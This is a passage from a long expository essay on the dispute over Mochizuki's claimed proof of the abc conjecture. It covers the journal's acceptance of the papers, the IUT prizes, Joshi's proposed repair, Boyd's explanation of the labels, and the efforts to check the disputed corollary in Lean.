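Masaki Kashiwara and Tamagawa were chief co-editors for the papers and formed a special committee without Mochizuki, according to Kyoto Shimbun's *Publication of Proof of "ABC Conjecture," Modern Math Challenge* (2020). They announced the acceptance at a press conference on 3 April 2020. Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published* reports that Kashiwara said there that Mochizuki had attended none of the board meetings about the papers and that the journal had published work by other board members before. Tamagawa said that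 the published version would include some comments on Scholze and Stix's criticism but no fundamental change. By Mochizuki's account, Tamagawa also told the *Asahi Shimbun* that he had "100 percent confidence in the refereeing". Tamagawa has called the theory an extremely intricate, machine-like structure that tires the brain, a remark the *Asahi Shimbun* repeated in 2023.

The only public account from someone who says the editors approached them is an anonymous, unconfirmed comment under *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture*. The commenter, signing as OP, wrote that the editors had asked them early on to join the team of referees. OP did not doubt Mochizuki's sincerity, but said the referees would have to check an extremely long work in an obscure style and then make its author rewrite much of it. OP declined, and advised the editors to reject the papers at once and reconsider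 them only after a complete rewriting. If the account is accurate, the editors heard the main complaint about the exposition near the start.

The special issue appeared on 5 March 2021. It contains a one-page preface and the four papers, which fill 719 pages by the page numbers in EMS Press' *Special issue on Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021).

### What the editors disclosed

The editors named the members of the special committee in the preface. They wrote of the referees only that "several mathematicians" had accepted an invitation, according to Jens Franke, who quoted the line in the comments on *ABC is Still a Conjecture*. They did not name the referees, release their reports, or say how they had dealt with the Scholze–Stix objection.

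That objection had been public for 17 months when the editors accepted the papers. The debate on Woit's blog came two months after the acceptance and almost a year before publication. The editors acknowledged receiving Woit's edited version of the debate and went ahead with publication. Woit reported hearing that they did not intend to release any information about their decision. By then, changing course would have meant withdrawing an acceptance they had just announced to the press.

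Journals normally keep referees anonymous, which protects people who give unwelcome advice. Franke argued that this reason applies much less to referees who approve a paper, and that journals could credit them by name. He knew of one journal outside mathematics, *Organic Syntheses*, that does something similar. Roberts wanted the referees of the IUT papers to come forward or the journal to release their reports. He mentioned that one referee of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture is publicly known. Woit doubted that names would change anyone's mind. He wanted the mathematical argument that had persuaded the committee, which the editors could have published without identifying its author.

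### Why acceptance moved few number theorists

When a journal accepts a paper, its editors vouch that competent referees have read it and found it new, interesting and, as far as they can tell, correct. Referees do not normally check every line. A commenter named Jay Watt said he admits this in every report he writes. Woit answered that editors expect far more from the referees of a claim this large. Even so, mathematicians treat acceptance as a provisional judgment, useful mainly for papers they have no time to examine.

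A journal can also publish a correct proof long before mathematicians agree that it is correct. Mizan Khan, another commenter, recalled Kurt Heegner, who in 1952 published a solution to the class number one problem, which asks for which square roots of negative numbers unique factorization holds. Number theorists acknowledged that it was essentially correct only in the late 1960s, after Bryan Birch and Harold Stark had worked through it. PRIMS could likewise have published a correct proof in IUT before most mathematicians recognize it. But Heegner's readers were persuaded because Birch and Stark explained his argument, after publication alone had failed to persuade them for more than a decade.

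The specialists who would ordinarily have relied on the journal already knew that two experts had signed an objection to a specific step in IUT. The journal offered them a favorable verdict from unnamed referees, without explanation. Kiran Kedlaya, who had lectured at Oxford and spent years on the papers, said in April 2020 that opinion had changed little since 2018. Edward Frenkel of Berkeley preferred to wait for the published version. The published proof of Corollary 3.12 was broadly the one that readers had been getting stuck on, so they had nothing new to assess.

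Woit knew of no other case in which a reputable journal had published a major proof over the public objections of experts. Timothy Chow thought this was only partly new. He argued that mathematicians hesitate to call a paper wrong unless they can point to a provably false statement, so dubious papers by famous authors often get published despite experts' private doubts. His example was Wu-Yi Hsiang's claimed proof of the Kepler conjecture, published before Hales's. He found the IUT case unusual because two people who were not referees had spoken up before publication. Woit replied that Hsiang had followed a well-known line of attack, and doubted that Hsiang's editors had known of expert objections when they published.

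### Whether the editors acted properly

Editors of mathematical journals often publish in their own journals. Hiraku Nakajima, a former member of the PRIMS board, said that this breaks no rules if the author stays out of the review. Volker Mehrmann, then president of the European Mathematical Society, confirmed that it would not violate the society's guidelines. He added that the society has no control over the journal's content and that he had not known of the announcement in advance. There is no public evidence that Mochizuki took part in the decision.

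Mochizuki also has a reasonable answer to why he did not submit the papers elsewhere. Tamagawa is a pioneer of anabelian geometry, from which IUT grew, and Mochizuki argues that this made PRIMS by far the best qualified journal, perhaps the only one. He thinks it inconceivable that Kashiwara and Tamagawa would compromise on the highest standards. Dupuy, who does not accept the papers as a proof, granted in a comment on *Latest on abc* that five first-rate international referees might have understood the argument and found it complete.

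The commenter DrB thought that specialists need not answer every objection from outside their field, and warned that critics could otherwise delay publication indefinitely. Editors do need some protection against that. But Scholze and Stix had raised one objection to one corollary, and the critics were asking for a reply, which would not give them the power to block publication. Mehrmann said that if the editors had "waved away these criticisms" and published without major revisions, it would reflect badly on them and on Mochizuki.

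Mochizuki's recusal kept him out of the meetings, but the people who remained were his colleagues at the same institute, handling the largest claim anyone there had made. Woit thought an independent journal should have refereed the papers. He also speculated, without offering evidence, that the referees might have feared for their careers if they had said no. The case for an independent journal does not require anyone to have acted in bad faith, since colleagues who have heard an author explain a theory for years can find it harder than strangers do to notice what he has left unexplained.

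The length of the review is weak evidence for the proof, because seven and a half years could equally mean that the referees were unusually thorough or that they could not understand it. A commenter signing as naf described spending most of three months on the papers in 2013 and being shocked to find, at Corollary 3.12, that nothing was really proved. Naf thought that people who spend much longer on the papers find it almost impossible to give up hope, and that the papers contain no simple false statement that would force them to. An anonymous mathematician quoted by Scientific American sympathized with the referees, asking what chance one referee had if the best mathematicians had tried and failed to work out what was going on.

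From what is known, the editors followed the usual rules on conflicts of interest. Their weak point is that they said nothing about Corollary 3.12, the step Scholze and Stix dispute. If they had a good answer, they would have lost nothing by printing it, and a page or two of mathematics would have done more for the papers' credibility than acceptance did.

### The two reviewing databases

Mathematicians also look up papers in two databases, zbMATH Open and the American Mathematical Society's Mathematical Reviews, which readers search through MathSciNet. Both publish signed reviews of papers that have already appeared. Their editors invite a mathematician to describe each paper, not to referee it again, but reviewers can still express doubts. Woit quoted a reviewer in Mathematical Reviews who wrote that many key statements in Hsiang's paper had no acceptable proofs.

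The editors of zbMATH Open chose Scholze to review the IUT papers, and he repeated in his review that the argument for Corollary 3.12 is not a proof. Mathematical Reviews chose Mohamed Saïdi, whom Roberts names as a firm supporter. Both reviewers had already taken a side, but readers at least know who they are, unlike the journal's referees. A number theorist deciding whether to cite the abc conjecture as a theorem will therefore find a review by a leading critic in one database and by an ally of Mochizuki in the other.

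Mochizuki wrote in 2021 that other mathematicians could now quote his results as proven in a leading journal. Woit doubted that a reputable journal would publish work that depended on them. The main example of such work so far, the 2022 paper with explicit constants, came from Mochizuki's own circle. It appeared in the *Kodai Mathematical Journal* and won a prize two years later.

### Two prizes from one donor

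The money came from Nobuo Kawakami, founder of the Japanese internet company Dwango. On 7 July 2023 the organizers of ZEN University, which was then still in planning, announced two prizes together with a new Inter-universal Geometry Center. Fumiharu Kato directed the center and Fesenko was his deputy. The terms, from ZEN University's *Establishment of International Award for IUT Theory and First IUGC Conference* (2023), were as follows:

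| | IUT Innovator Prize | IUT Challenger Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The best paper with a new and important development in IUT or a related field | The first paper to show an inherent flaw in IUT |
| Amount | $20,000 to $100,000 a year for ten years from 2024 | $1,000,000, once |
| Condition | Submission to a mathematical journal | Peer review and publication in a journal that MathSciNet covers and that has published at least ten papers on arithmetic geometry in the past ten years |
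| Who decides | A panel of IUT experts whom the center appoints | Kawakami alone, by a method he keeps secret |

The current wording, in ZEN Mathematics Center's *Introduction of the IUT Challenger Prize*, differs slightly. It refers to "an essential flaw" and allows a paper that a journal has accepted but not yet published. The center receives submissions on Kawakami's behalf, and its staff also run Project LANA's effort to check IUT in Lean.

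The first Innovator Prize went to the 2022 paper by Mochizuki and his four co-authors, at the maximum of $100,000. Fesenko, the center's deputy director, declined his share, according to ZEN University's *1st IUT innovator award winning paper decided*, and the others hoped to donate theirs to RIMS for research on IUT and anabelian geometry. The center chose the experts on the panel, which gave the prize to a paper by the center's own deputy director and the theory's founder. The panel may well have picked the best paper on IUT, but the award is not independent evidence that the theory is right, because the prize rules assume that it is.

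### Whether the bounty could reveal an error

The LANA Project (2026) calls the Challenger Prize an unusual incentive in mathematics. Kawakami said he wanted to attract more mathematicians to the question, because learning enough to argue about IUT had come to take too much time and effort even for very good ones. The peer-review condition also serves a purpose, since Mochizuki could not dismiss a refutation that met it as unrefereed, which is his complaint about the Scholze–Stix note.

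An elliptic curve that violated the inequality in Corollary 3.12 would be easy to recognize as a winning entry, but there may be none to find. A challenger would most likely have to argue, as Scholze and Stix did, that a step in the proof does not follow. It is unclear from the reward's terms whether an unproved step counts as an inherent flaw when the conclusion might still be true.

A paper refuting the proof would also need referees, and its evaluation would meet the same difficulty that stalled the evaluation of IUT. If a journal's editors asked supporters of IUT, they would probably say that the challenger had misunderstood the theory, as Mochizuki has said of his other critics. If the editors asked other arithmetic geometers, Mochizuki's side could dismiss them as unqualified. Many journals would also have little interest in a long explanation of why most of their readers do not believe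 another paper.

The challenger would then have to persuade Kawakami, who says he is not a mathematician and not competent to judge the arguments. He has not said whom he would consult, and the experts closest to him work on the theory he is paying to promote.

The offer is therefore worth much less than a million dollars to anyone deciding whether to pursue it. Mochizuki estimates that learning IUT properly takes from half a year to two or three years. A mathematician who expected to need two years, and saw one chance in ten of getting a refutation past both a journal and Kawakami, would earn $100,000 on average, an amount an admirer of the theory can receive for a single good paper. A critic who thinks Scholze and Stix settled the matter in ten pages has even less reason to begin.

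Fesenko has written that nobody has so far tried to nominate a paper for the prize, and he presents the absence of any refereed refutation as a point in favor of IUT. This is very weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks the proof is as likely to be right as wrong, and that if it is wrong, the prize has a 90 percent chance of going unclaimed for several years. Learning that nobody has claimed it should raise that person's confidence in the proof from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

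## Other mathematicians' readings and Joshi's proposed repair

A few people outside Mochizuki's circle have kept working on IUT since 2018. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona has gone furthest. He visited RIMS on sabbatical in 2018 as Mochizuki's guest, and has since written a series of papers that rebuild the theory with other tools and, he says, complete the proof of the abc conjecture.

### Two versions of the same arithmetic

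Joshi starts from a gap he finds in Mochizuki's papers, which he says never show that there is more than one arithmetic holomorphic structure. In *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture* (2025), he uses classical Teichmüller theory, the study of how surfaces can be deformed, to explain the problem.

Gluing together the opposite sides of a rectangle with sides 1 and 2 gives a doughnut-shaped surface. A rectangle with sides 1 and ½ has the same proportions, so it gives the same surface in complex geometry, and treating the two surfaces as different there leads to a contradiction. In Teichmüller theory, the rectangles correspond to the complex numbers 2i and i/2, which are two different points of a larger space. Joshi thinks Mochizuki wants two versions of the arithmetic of one number field to differ in this way. Mochizuki has no space in which they are different points, so he attaches labels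 to them.

Joshi finds such a space in the p-adic numbers. Number theorists usually do p-adic analysis in a field called C_p, which they get by adding the roots of all polynomials to the p-adic numbers and then adding the limits of sequences. In 2018, Kiran Kedlaya, one of the Oxford lecturers, and Michael Temkin showed that there is another field K that can be matched with C_p in a way that preserves sums and products, but never in a way that also preserves nearness. Both fields contain the p-adic numbers, and Joshi treats them as two versions of p-adic arithmetic. He needs fields this large because any matching between finite extensions of the p-adic numbers that preserves sums and products also preserves sizes, and so nearness.

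An elliptic curve defined over the p-adic numbers has an analytic form over each of the large fields K and C_p. Joshi proves that these two forms are not isomorphic, although the curve's symmetry group is the same in both cases. This is relevant to Scholze's argument that passing from curves to groups adds no freedom. Joshi accepts the theorem behind that argument, but points out that the group does not determine which large field is being used.

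He also gives an example that needs no p-adic numbers. Replacing T by √T turns the power series in a variable T into the power series in √T, so the two number systems are isomorphic. It also turns the elliptic curve y² = x(x − 1)(x − T) into y² = x(x − 1)(x − √T). Both number systems lie inside a larger one that contains all fractional powers of T, where the two curves are different. The Tate parameter of the first curve is divisible by T exactly twice, and that of the second only once. So two isomorphic copies can differ in a way that changes sizes, and this difference doesn't depend on how they are labeled.

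### From one prime to a claimed proof of abc

Much of the mathematics Joshi uses against Scholze and Stix is Scholze's own work. K and C_p are both perfectoid fields, the kind on which Scholze built his theory of perfectoid spaces. His tilting operation turns such a field into one in which p equals 0, and different fields can have the same tilt. The fields that share the tilt of C_p correspond to the points of a geometric object called the Fargues–Fontaine curve, which Joshi takes as the Teichmüller space for a single prime.

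The shared tilt gives a common scale for comparing sizes. If p has size 1/p in C_p, it has size 1/p^λ in K, for some exponent λ other than 1. An elliptic curve has a Tate parameter at each point of the Fargues–Fontaine curve, and the parameter's size varies from point to point. Joshi plans to average over a well-chosen set of points and use the average to bound the Tate parameter at the point for C_p.

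For a number field, Joshi makes such a choice at every prime. Together the choices must satisfy the product formula. For a nonzero fraction, this means that its usual size multiplied by all its p-adic sizes is 1. The number 12, for example, has usual size 12, and its p-adic size is 1/4 at the prime 2, 1/3 at the prime 3 and 1 at every other prime. Joshi constructs a space of all these versions of a number field and a map from the space to itself, the global Frobenius, which changes the sizes at all primes simultaneously. He identifies this map with Mochizuki's log-link.

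Joshi's proof of Corollary 3.12 is in *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III* (Joshi, 2025), a paper of more than 150 pages that he still marks as a preliminary version for comments. He collects the theta values from many versions of the arithmetic into one region and enlarges it so that the theory's symmetries map it to itself. A long part of the paper, his "Rosetta Stone", matches his objects with Mochizuki's Hodge theaters, links and indeterminacies. In a fourth paper, Joshi claims to prove the abc conjecture by following IUT IV, with some clarifications and what he calls necessary missing details.

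He justifies the enlargement on the grounds that a set that is hard to measure can be placed inside a larger set that is easier to measure, and any upper bound for the larger set also holds for the smaller one. In the example with l = 5, the region's log-volume must be at least −h, the log-volume of the q-pilot, and at most −2.5h + E, where E does not depend on h. Enlarging the region makes the lower bound easier to satisfy and the upper bound harder. The existence of many versions of arithmetic does not by itself establish either bound, so a referee would have to check that both hold for the same region.

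Joshi's best evidence that an argument with this structure can work comes from the geometric case, in which a Riemann surface replaces the number field and a family of elliptic curves over that surface replaces the single elliptic curve. Amorós, Bogomolov, Katzarkov and Pantev proved the Szpiro inequality for such families in 2000, and Zhang gave a simpler proof in 2001. Joshi argues that these proofs contain counterparts of both of Mochizuki's links and of Corollary 3.12, with a relation between loops on the surface in place of the product formula. He recommends learning this case first, and notes that mathematicians also proved the Mordell conjecture (now Faltings's theorem) in its geometric form before the arithmetic one.

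This is closer to the worked example the Oxford audience wanted than anything the speakers there offered, but it cannot replace the arithmetic estimates. The geometric proofs can use known deformations of actual surfaces, while in the arithmetic case Joshi has to establish both the deformations and the inequality drawn from them.

### Both sides wrong

In his March 2025 report, Joshi goes through the Scholze–Stix note section by section and calls every mathematical assertion in it incorrect. Scholze and Stix consider the copies of Hodge theaters redundant, but Joshi cites his own theorems to argue that distinct Hodge theaters exist. In response to their main argument, the loop of six real lines, he says that the Θ-link does carry the scaling factors j². He regards these factors as actual differences of scale between two versions of arithmetic, and so sees no reason to expect the loop to close.

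That would refute the claim that the scales must agree. Scholze and Stix also argued that nobody has shown how to get a bound on h when the scales differ, and such a bound requires the two estimates.

Joshi's verdict on Scholze and Stix's note is also too sweeping. They wrote about Hodge theaters as Mochizuki defines them, and Joshi agrees that Mochizuki's definitions do not keep track of the large fields. In a November 2025 letter to Woit, Joshi says he and Scholze discussed this in May and June 2024 and agreed that Mochizuki gives no mathematical way to tell such isomorphic objects apart. If so, Scholze and Stix read the papers correctly on this point. Joshi's theorems are about richer objects that he defined afterwards.

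Joshi also criticizes Mochizuki. He thinks the theory works because p-adic arithmetic comes in many versions, and that people around Mochizuki have been wrong for a decade to say it rests on anabelian geometry. He also thinks Mochizuki's paper on "and" and "or" merely declares the structures to be distinct. Still, he credits Mochizuki with the central idea, that the arithmetic of a fixed number field can be deformed, and he concludes that Joshi's own papers and Mochizuki's four together now prove the abc conjecture.

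### What Mochizuki and Scholze made of it

Mochizuki dismissed Joshi's preprints in a March 2024 report and again, without naming Joshi, in his October 2025 report. He questions Joshi's credentials and quotes an unnamed mathematician who described the preprints' use of the term "arithmetic holomorphic structure" as "linguistic trickery". According to Joshi, Mochizuki has twice denied that perfectoid fields have anything to do with IUT.

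Joshi replies that Mochizuki had not read his paper on number fields, because the 2024 report never mentions it. But he concedes that the first version of his claimed proof of abc, posted in March 2024, did not use the global Frobenius at a critical point. His letter says he has fixed the issue Mochizuki raised, which suggests at least one objection was sound. He sent corrected versions to Mochizuki and Scholze in October 2024 and posted them in February 2025.

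Scholze's reasons for disagreeing with Joshi are harder to establish. Woit (2025), in *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, reports the disagreement and says that all the experts he asked were pessimistic, but he gives none of their arguments. In 2020, Scholze held that the only actual mistake was the inconsistent matching of the real lines. This suggests that learning the copies can differ would not change his mind, and that he would want to see the inequality derived.

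Joshi complained in his letter that experts were whispering to Woit without offering any mathematics. He wrote that nobody had raised a further objection with him, in public or in private, since October 2024, and that Mochizuki had not answered a recent invitation to talk by video. His complaint is fair, because pessimism from unnamed people doesn't refute his papers. But one would expect silence whether or not the papers are right, because they form a long series in which later papers depend on earlier ones, and after a decade of IUT few specialists want to spend months on another proof of the same corollary.

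Woit hoped that Joshi would submit the papers to a reputable journal and that referees would either find the flaw or vouch for the proof. He saw no point in non-experts discussing it until an expert other than Joshi had gone through it and could explain it to others. In his reply, Joshi named neither a journal that had accepted the papers nor a specialist who had checked them. The papers had not changed the general view by August 2026, when *Spektrum* described the state of the field.

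### Boyd's explanation of the labels

James Douglas Boyd came to IUT as an interviewer. In January 2025 the Arithmetic and Homotopic Galois Theory network of the CNRS, the French research organization, announced his interviews with the anabelian geometers at RIMS (AHGT 2025). Boyd also talked to Mochizuki at length about IUT. In September he published the article that Mochizuki denounced, and then explained his reasoning in comments under Woit's post.

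Boyd traces the labels to a worry Mochizuki expressed in the early 2000s about what he calls ∈-loops, in which a set belongs to itself (∈ means "belongs to"). The standard axioms of set theory forbid this. According to Boyd, he and Mochizuki worked out that the loop comes from prime-strips, IUT's collections of data attached to primes. The theory treats a set p of primes at which the curve behaves badly as though it were the set P of all primes. Since p belongs to P, setting them equal makes p belong to itself. Mochizuki prevents this by giving the two sides different labels and placing them in different universes, which are sets large enough to do ordinary mathematics in.

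Boyd compares this to entering the left side of a faulty expression on one computer and the right side on another, so that neither reports an error. He says Scholze and Stix run the whole expression on one computer and immediately get an error message.

The Reciprocity Project tutorial makes nearly the same comparison. The algebra program Mathematica has a command, Hold, that stores an expression without evaluating it, so one can enter 2 + 2 = 5 under Hold without being told it is false. The writer thinks labels similarly keep false identifications from being exposed, and that this goes against the spirit of number theory, where one can always compute. The tutorial is unsigned, and its writer's history with IUT is so similar to Boyd's that one cannot safely count the two as independent converts.

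Boyd's derivation of the ∈-loop doesn't work as he states it. The set {3} is a subset of {2, 3} but not a member of it, because the members are the numbers 2 and 3. If p is a subset of a larger set P, setting p equal to P is false, but it doesn't make p a member of itself. Boyd himself calls ∈-loops a euphemism and says the real problem is identifying things that are not equal.

The comparison with computers has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the labeled statement is an error. "1 inch = 2.54 centimeters" becomes false if one deletes the units, but the units are not hiding a mistake, and labels can do the same job. It would be a mistake to compare a number in inches with a number in centimeters without converting, and Scholze and Stix say that Mochizuki's argument ends with a comparison of this kind. They object to that final comparison, while Boyd's account places the fault in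 the grid of theaters itself.

Mochizuki makes this point against him, arguing that if the grid contained a contradiction, neither the grid nor the algorithm of Theorem 3.11 would exist. He says that no professional mathematician, including Scholze and Stix, has claimed this since 2012. That is true of Scholze and Stix's note, which treats the theorem as trivial rather than false. Mochizuki also denies that universes protect anything from contradiction, and says they are used only as they already are in Grothendieck's theory of fundamental groups.

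Several people who otherwise disagree question Mochizuki's emphasis on universes. Joshi searched the four published papers and found that the term "∈-loop" first occurs after Mochizuki has completed the proof of abc. The word "universe" also plays no part in the proof, and Scholze and Stix use neither term. David Roberts commented under Woit's post that number theory would work just as well without the axiom that forbids such loops, so a theory in danger of creating them has been set up badly. He complained that Mochizuki uses "universe" in conflicting ways, and compared the labels to two people worrying that they must put their names on their own copies of the complex numbers. Boyd agreed that the preoccupation with loops was a sign that something had gone wrong.

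Roberts and Boyd both criticize Mochizuki's use of labels, but Roberts thinks the labels do nothing, while Boyd thinks they do something illegitimate. They may disagree partly because it is hard to tell from Mochizuki's explanations what the labels are for.

Boyd has "grave doubts" about the abc proof and says he can offer nothing firmer than Scholze and Stix do. His article is therefore more useful as a record of how Mochizuki thinks than as another check of the proof. Woit thought Boyd had done a great job of explaining Mochizuki's thinking. The commenter DL found the article garbled and feared that it made a plain question of correctness look like a matter of philosophy. Over the previous decade, DL had pointed out perhaps eight to ten errors in other people's claimed proofs. Most authors thought for a few days that DL had misunderstood, then agreed there was a gap, and withdrew the claim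 if they could not repair the proof within a few months.

### Anabelian geometry without abc

Boyd is more hopeful about the rest of the theory. He separates the setup of IUT (the grid and the Θ-link) from the algorithms that rebuild number systems from their symmetry groups. The algorithms have a different history, and he thinks other mathematicians can extract them. One example is mono-anabelian transport, which carries data from one copy of a structure to another by reconstructing it from the group they share. Boyd says Mochizuki is on record as not being particularly interested in the abc conjecture, and that colleagues such as Emmanuel Lepage also care mainly about anabelian geometry. Boyd told Mochizuki he hoped they could set the abc dispute aside.

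Spektrum introduces anabelian geometry through closed loops on a surface. On a sphere, every loop can shrink to a point, but a doughnut has two basic kinds that cannot, one around the hole and the other around the tube. The loops therefore reveal something about the surface's shape, as symmetry groups do for equations. Stix is one of the mathematicians who work on such questions without any reference to abc.

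Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician who has worked in Kyoto since 2019, is trying to bring these people together. He finds many of IUT's concepts helpful, but he also wants to discuss approaches that do not depend on the disputed theory. He told Spektrum that the situation is social as well as mathematical, which makes the discussion difficult. His answer is a research year in Kyoto with guests from around the world, intended to help new collaborations start.

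The program, in RIMS's *Arithmetic, Homotopy, and Geometry*, runs from March 2027 to April 2028 and has three seasons:

- **April to June 2027:** how the shape of a geometric object limits its rational points, including estimates of heights.
- **September to November 2027:** the border between anabelian geometry and the theory of motives, another of Grothendieck's projects, which studies geometric objects through simpler, linear data.
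- **February to March 2028:** combinatorial methods, with links to braids, knots and graphs.

IUT appears by name only once in the description, in the first season, as one of several approaches to heights. Mochizuki is on that season's five-member committee. Collas leads the overall committee, which includes Hoshi and Tamagawa from RIMS, mathematicians from Lille and Paris, and Minhyong Kim, who helped organize the Oxford workshop. The sponsors include CNRS and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science.

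In a program like this, people with no stake in abc could use the reconstruction algorithms to prove smaller theorems, which other specialists could check against known mathematics. IUT has lacked such results from the start. They would show that the algorithms are sound and useful, but would do little to settle Corollary 3.12, since Scholze and Stix did not dispute the algorithms, only what Mochizuki concludes from them.

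## Attempts to settle the question in Lean

Mochizuki's group at RIMS and Project LANA, an international team run from ZEN University's mathematics center, are each trying to write the disputed part of IUT in Lean. Both started with the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. They have exchanged code but disagree about what it achieves.

### Mochizuki's plan

In July 2025 Mochizuki took part online in a Lean conference that the center held in Tokyo. According to Project LANA, he wrote to Adam Topaz, one of its leaders, immediately afterwards. His October 2025 report, largely a reply to Boyd, ends with a section on the importance of Lean for IUT. It also mentions research on linking chatbots to Lean, which he had heard about from Chinese speakers at the Tokyo conference. He hopes such systems will one day write reliable accounts of formalized mathematics and reply to articles like Boyd's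 so that he doesn't have to.

In April 2026 Mochizuki set out a plan for joint work with Hoshi, Yamashita and Y. Yang. He writes that the logic of IUT is "rather simple", so he welcomes a machine check but mainly wants to use Lean for communication, as a record of the argument that nobody can misread. He thinks two vicious circles have blocked communication so far. When he tells people that the supposedly hard parts are elementary, they feel insulted or refuse to believe that abc could follow from anything so simple. When they ask for a transparent summary before spending months on the papers, the experts reply that they must study the papers to understand the logic. A computer can check a Lean file in a fraction of a second, so a reader could trust the logic first and study the theory later. Mochizuki adds that people avoid investing in a sinking ship, and that Lean can create confidence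 that does not depend on anyone's standing.

A Lean file would settle the question if it contained a proof of the disputed part. If the file assumes that part, it gives confidence only in the steps that come after it.

The plan has five stages:

1. The derivation of Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11.
2. The proof of Theorem 3.11, taking IUT I and II for granted.
3. IUT I and II, taking for granted Mochizuki's earlier results on anabelian geometry, Frobenioids and theta functions.
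4. Those earlier results, from papers of 1995 to 2015.
5. The numerical part, in IUT IV and the 2022 paper with explicit constants.

In April the group was in the early, "skeletal" part of stage 1. Mochizuki expects that his group will have to write stages 1 and 2 itself, and that others, perhaps with AI systems, can do stages 4 and 5 and, to a lesser extent, stage 3. AI systems have already formalized background theory on that scale. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model developed Fontaine theory, a standard tool for p-adic Galois groups, on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that AxiomMath's agents turned the Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,650 pages on algebraic geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. However, the disputed step is in stage 1, where the difficulty is that readers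 cannot find a complete argument to translate.

Mochizuki first thought he would need a model of the language of set theory inside Lean. He describes the constructions of IUT as "mutations", algorithms that use a formula of set theory to turn one type of mathematical object into another, and studying these formulas in general requires such a model. A Japanese researcher, Shogo Saito, had built one, but Mochizuki was surprised to find nothing of the kind in Mathlib. After consulting Lean experts, he concluded that the first two stages do not need one and that ordinary Lean types for the inputs and outputs are enough. This fits Joshi's observation that universes play no part in the proof of abc.

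### The code for "3.11.5 implies 3.12"

Mochizuki divides the derivation of the corollary into four parts. In the first, the algorithm of Theorem 3.11 takes the data glued by the Θ-link and produces the blurred region for the Θ-pilot. The second, which he calls descent, is the claim that, up to the three indeterminacies, one can build this region from only the glued data and the symmetry groups of a column. In the third, he takes the hull of the region and a determinant to get something with a single size. Together these parts give his "Theorem 3.11.5", which does not appear in the four papers. In the fourth, he feeds the q-pilot into the algorithm and compares the two pilots inside one ring structure.

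The Lean code covers only the fourth part. Mochizuki describes the code without printing it, and says it needs more detail before he can release it. His diagram of the argument starts from Theorem 3.11.5, which indicates that the code assumes Theorem 3.11, the descent, and everything in IUT I and II that they rest on. The argument also uses two properties that Mochizuki claims for the algorithm. The first, simultaneous holomorphic expressibility, means that the construction makes sense in the ring structures on both sides of the Θ-link. The second, the input prime-strip link, relates the algorithm's input data to its output data.

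The value of the code depends on how it expresses the second property. If the link between input and output is strong enough to place the q-pilot's size among the possible outputs, the corollary follows immediately. The code would then need to prove that link from the definitions, because assuming it would amount to assuming the corollary. Outsiders cannot check whether Mochizuki's group has proved or assumed the link until he releases the code. The group is now writing code for the second and third parts, which he considers slightly less trivial than the first.

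### The people and methods of Project LANA

LANA stands for "Lean for anabelian geometry". Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, got the idea from a project that Scholze started. In December 2020 Scholze challenged Lean users to check one of his theorems, and a team led by Topaz and Johan Commelin completed the check in July 2022. People then asked Commelin whether they should use Lean on IUT. He answered that it would make sense only if Japanese experts on the theory took part, as he recalled in ZEN University's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026).

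Kato contacted Commelin, of Utrecht University, and Topaz, of the University of Alberta. Kedlaya joined in April 2024, and Hoshi became the fifth core member later that year. Including students and postdocs, the team has just over ten people. The team did not disclose the project until 31 March 2026.

The project has ties to Mochizuki's side. Two of its five core members, Kato and Hoshi, have close links to him. Kawakami, who offers the Challenger Prize, helps fund it, as do the educational organizations behind ZEN University. LANA's members say they are neutral and wanted some independence from Mochizuki, but they rely on Hoshi to explain the theory. Topaz and Commelin came to the project from their work on Scholze's theorem. If the ties to Mochizuki had any effect, it would probably be to favor a positive verdict, which the team has not reached.

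LANA's main activity has been discussion. Its members held five intensive "bootcamps" between February 2025 and February 2026, in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. They are also writing the foundations of anabelian geometry in Lean, such as the theory of fundamental groups, and some of that work is going into Mathlib.

LANA replaces some of Mochizuki's objects with simpler ones to make the disputed passage manageable. The most important is the basic prime-strip, a substitute for the data that the Θ-link glues together. One part of it contains the local symmetry groups and the units they act on, and the other is a copy of the real line with one marked negative point, the pilot. Project LANA admits that this discards much of the original structure but believes that the loss is almost negligible for the step in question. Scholze and Stix defended their simplifications in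 a similar way, and Mochizuki told them that they were discussing a different theory. It would be hard for him to say the same about basic prime-strips, since his own April plan uses them under that name.

Lean also helps with a question that caused trouble in Kyoto, whether it matters if one forgets where an object came from. LANA's example is the group of all rearrangements of n objects. With six objects, 15 rearrangements swap a single pair and 15 swap three pairs. If one keeps only the rule for combining rearrangements and forgets the objects, the two kinds become indistinguishable, because the group has a symmetry that exchanges them. For any other n from 3 upward, one can recover the objects from the group. In Mathlib, the rearrangements come with both the combining rule and the action on the objects. A programmer can define a copy with only the combining rule, which Lean will treat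 as a group with no objects attached.

The example confirms Mochizuki's general point that forgetting can have consequences, but it does not meet Scholze's challenge to find a place in the proof of Corollary 3.12 where forgetting changes the result.

### The "wall"

LANA's members ran into the same difficulty, which they call the "wall", at their first bootcamp and never got past it. At first they could describe it only roughly, as the question of how one may compare the q-pilot with the Θ-pilot. In San Diego in February 2026, they asked Hoshi how the algorithm's input and output are related, what it means for a certain isomorphism to be "essentially the identity", and why the q-pilot should appear among the results that the indeterminacies allow. The discussion narrowed their question to whether a particular diagram commutes once one allows for the indeterminacies Ind1, Ind2 and Ind3.

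The interim report of July 2026 does not dispute the main ideas of Theorem 3.11, though it treats much of the background as given. It explains, for instance, how the algorithm recovers definite powers of q from the symmetry groups. Such reconstructions usually determine a number only up to an unknown exponent, so without more information one would be comparing the q-pilot with unknown powers of q. Mochizuki removes the ambiguity with the theta function, which has a zero of order exactly one at a known point. LANA considers this one of the most important technical elements of the theorem.

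The report also makes precise what it would mean for the two sides of a link to share something. LANA's example links the ordinary whole numbers with the polynomials whose coefficients are 0, 1 and 2, with arithmetic modulo 3. In both systems every nonzero element is a product of primes, apart from a sign, and there are infinitely many primes. One can therefore match the primes of the two systems in any way, and the match will preserve multiplication but not addition. In the whole numbers 1 + 1 is the prime 2, but modulo 3 it is −1, which isn't a prime.

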